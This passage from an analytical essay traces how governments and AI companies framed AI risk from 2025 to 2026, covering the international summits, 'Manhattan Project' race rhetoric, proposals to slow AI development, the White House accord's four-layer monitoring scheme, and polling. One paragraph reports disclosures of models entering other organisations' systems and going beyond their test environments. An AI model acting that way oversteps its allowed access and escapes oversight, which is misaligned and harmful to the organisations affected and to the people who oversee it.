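Deseret News (2025) reports that Vance refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, but complained that the statement said too little about national security and global governance. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes a three-way rift in which the United States wanted light rules, Europe was tightening its own, and China was expanding AI through state-backed companies.

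Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Both institutes kept testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, so their work changed less than the way officials described it.

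Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, with no concrete commitments. The United States signed this one. MeriTalk contrasts the declaration's emphasis on voluntary, industry-led measures with the Bletchley text, and finds it close to the Trump administration's position. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the American message in New Delhi as a rejection of global governance. Three times as many countries signed as at Bletchley, probably because the declaration contained less to disagree about.

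China signed all three summit documents. It also has binding rules on generative AI, mainly about content and labelling. In September 2025, its standards body issued guidance that lists preventing loss of control among its principles. Like the European code, the guidance treats loss of control as one technical risk among many.

### The Manhattan Project as a reason to race

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually want more caution, but American officials have used the same history to argue for faster development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence first among its recommendations. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for AI in the supply of materials. Critics replied that the commission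 gave little evidence that the Chinese government was running such a programme. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, is now an under-secretary of state and was part of the American delegation in New Delhi.

In early 2025, Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the competition in AI "Manhattan Project 2" and said that the United States had to win it. His department, which inherited the laboratories of the first Manhattan Project, also runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. In the executive order launching it, Trump wrote that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025) and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

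This frame treats the danger as being as large as the nuclear one, but in Entman's terms it defines the problem as the risk that a rival will develop advanced AI first, and the remedy as speed. Unlike the comparison with the IAEA, it requires companies to give up nothing.

It also leaves out how the original race went. American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else carried on. The episode suggests that a race can continue after the reason for starting it is gone, and that poor intelligence about a rival makes this more likely. A supporter of the commission could answer that nobody in 1942 could have known the German project would fail, and that waiting to find out would have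 been reckless.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

By mid-2026 the administration had moved partly back towards oversight. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", but it also sets up a framework under which developers can have the government examine new models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as the most advanced. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* notes that the order says explicitly that it authorises no compulsory licence or approval, and quotes the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who thought the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled".

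In September a group of organisations asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could use it to draft a law (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). They complained about a lack of government accountability, since the public cannot judge a safety review whose standards are secret.

Meanwhile, people inside the industry began asking for a slower pace. In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI research, not for an immediate halt. In September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay with three proposals, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry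 jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the head of the company winning it should design the rules. The White House was less receptive. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, which Bolt (2026) reports approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

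Sacks's question is fair, but a company can slow down alone only by as much as it is willing to fall behind. Anthropic's own conduct gives a rough idea of how much that is. Amodei wants the law to require a wait before a new model helps to build its successor. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The company will therefore accept about a fifth of the delay it thinks necessary for everyone, although it may have other reasons for starting small.

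On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and how well they are aligned, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
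3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of all three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers resemble the way banks manage financial risk and differ greatly from nuclear inspection. IAEA inspectors answer to an international agency that can report a country to the UN Security Council, whereas the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The companies will write the standards together. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" and that Amodei called the document "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

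Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early December, Reuters reported that the White House had given the companies until the end of the month to form their internal teams and hire auditors. The deadline makes a broken promise easier to notice, but nobody has announced a penalty for breaking one.

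On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order leaves the legal definition unchanged, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, so the term now covers a hospital's scheduling software as well as the systems people fear. This can confuse the debate by making a warning about superintelligence in the usual sense sound like a complaint about all AI. Trump seems to have kept some of the older meaning. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that on 4 December he said the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

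In November Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the most advanced development generally. He also suggested letting the government block training runs or releases. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the race argument that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

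OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presents this as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic. As of early December, no part of the plan is binding.

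### Capability, China, money and party

Officials seldom explain why they changed how they describe AI, so the causes have to be inferred from timing, the wording of documents and comparisons between countries.

Official language about AI became calmer between 2023 and 2025, even though models improved a great deal, which suggests that better AI did not drive the framing. Evidence of capability explains more of what happened in 2026. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects this wording to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems, while Meta and OpenAI had reported models that went beyond their test environments. The close match is good evidence that these incidents influenced the text, but they do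 not explain why the government chose a voluntary accord over a law.

Rivalry with China appears openly in the American documents. In Paris, Vance promised to safeguard America's advantage and to have the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips. Three weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones. But the European Union faces the same rival and passed the AI Act anyway, so rivalry does not force a government to reject regulation. It does not rule out cooperation either. In a footnote, Amodei applauds the White House for setting up an AI incident hotline with China during a state visit in September 2026. Rivalry does seem to make any limit on American companies look like an advantage for China, the pattern Nathan Sears described in the failure to control the atomic bomb.

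Competition has affected policy in Europe too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, while leaving the rules for the largest models in force. Worry about competitiveness led the Commission to target protections against societal harm first, which suggests that businesses did not object mainly to talk of catastrophe.

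Companies and investors have also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Much of it came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to the main fund that supports Trump. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want more regulation.

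This spending shows what each funder wanted, but its effect on policy is harder to establish. Trump had revoked Biden's order seven months before Leading the Future existed, though technology investors had already supported his 2024 campaign. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. California passed SB 53 two months later. Money may matter most in less visible decisions, such as whether a committee votes on a bill.

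Party politics explains the timing of the American change better than anything else. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they linked to left-wing ideas, and Trump revoked it on the day he took office. DeepSeek's release of its model that same day cannot have prompted the decision, because Republicans had made the promise six months earlier. After Biden's administration made AI safety part of its programme, some of the opposition to it was probably opposition to Biden.

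Still, neither party is united. Gavin Newsom, the California governor who vetoed SB 1047, is a Democrat. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced AI for testing to the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. That bill comes closer to the nuclear model than anything the administration has adopted. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. If partisanship is the main cause, Congress should soon pass or at least advance stricter rules. If Democrats also hesitate, lobbying or fear of China would seem more important.

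### Public opinion

Most Americans favour regulation, whichever framing pollsters use. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov put the exact words of the extinction statement to 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 70% agreed. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked about the same statement a month earlier, 59% agreed. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

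These answers do not mean that most people expect to die because of AI. Survey respondents tend to agree with serious-sounding statements, and agreeing that preventing extinction should be "a global priority" commits them to nothing. When Rethink Priorities also asked in 2023 what was most likely to cause human extinction, about 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The share choosing AI may be higher now, after the warnings and break-outs of 2026.

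Ordinary voters differ less by party than their leaders do. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. Some of the rise among Democrats may be a reaction to Trump's embrace of the industry. Pew found a wider gap in trust, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats having at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. When Gallup asked about slower development, large majorities in both parties favored it.

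Public opinion can hardly have caused the US government's turn away from AI safety in 2025, because the public wanted rules while the government was removing them. But it may have limited how far the government could go. Senators would probably not have voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws if they had thought that blocking them was popular.

### Which messages change people's minds

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, though most measure attitudes and not votes. Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiments that headlines about extinction raised worry about extinction without consistently lowering worry about present harms. *Deceptive Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Elections Strengthen Support for AI Ban* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) tested a societal message. In a survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans, people who learned that campaigns had used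 AI to deceive voters became more supportive of stopping AI development, but did not think much worse of the party responsible.

That result suggests that drastic measures can win support without fear of extinction, contrary to a common assumption. Hearing about election lies, which threaten nobody's life, made some people more willing to stop a whole technology. It would be more useful to know whether the change lasts and whether it affects how anyone votes.

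Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of a longer argument. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Audience members anonymously answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

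In one question, respondents chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose only from about 50% to 57%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median moved so far because the ranges are wide and a few people crossing a boundary can shift it.

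People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern among the others is clearer, but the survey cannot show why it occurred. Newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have had fewer counterarguments to use against a skilled speaker.

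The study is also weak evidence about the wider public. About 180 people came, and only 89 answered both surveys. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed with the extinction statement before it began, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and no follow-up weeks later. Some participants may have given higher answers because they thought the speaker expected them, and the speaker was one of the two people who ran the study. The study does show that an hour of argument can immediately change some interested people's views, but that most will keep the views they had.

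Safety advocates may have asked policymakers for less than they thought necessary because they believed it was all they could get. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he and others had expected AI to change policy as deeply as nuclear weapons changed geopolitics, but that most officials still saw it as the latest consumer app. Many advocates therefore asked for transparency laws, chip controls and data about jobs, measures that Amodei admits "are not enough". This could partly explain why so few official texts contain strong duties, although it is the recollection of one participant who now wants stronger measures.

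By October, advocates could speak more plainly, and scientists were again citing the nuclear precedent. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the so-called godfathers of AI wanted governments to approach it like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, but the White House showed little interest. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw AI's leaders, who were delivering the message, as a political liability.

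Anthropic used the strongest official wording of the autumn in its leaked prospectus for investors, warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports. American companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue them over any they leave out.
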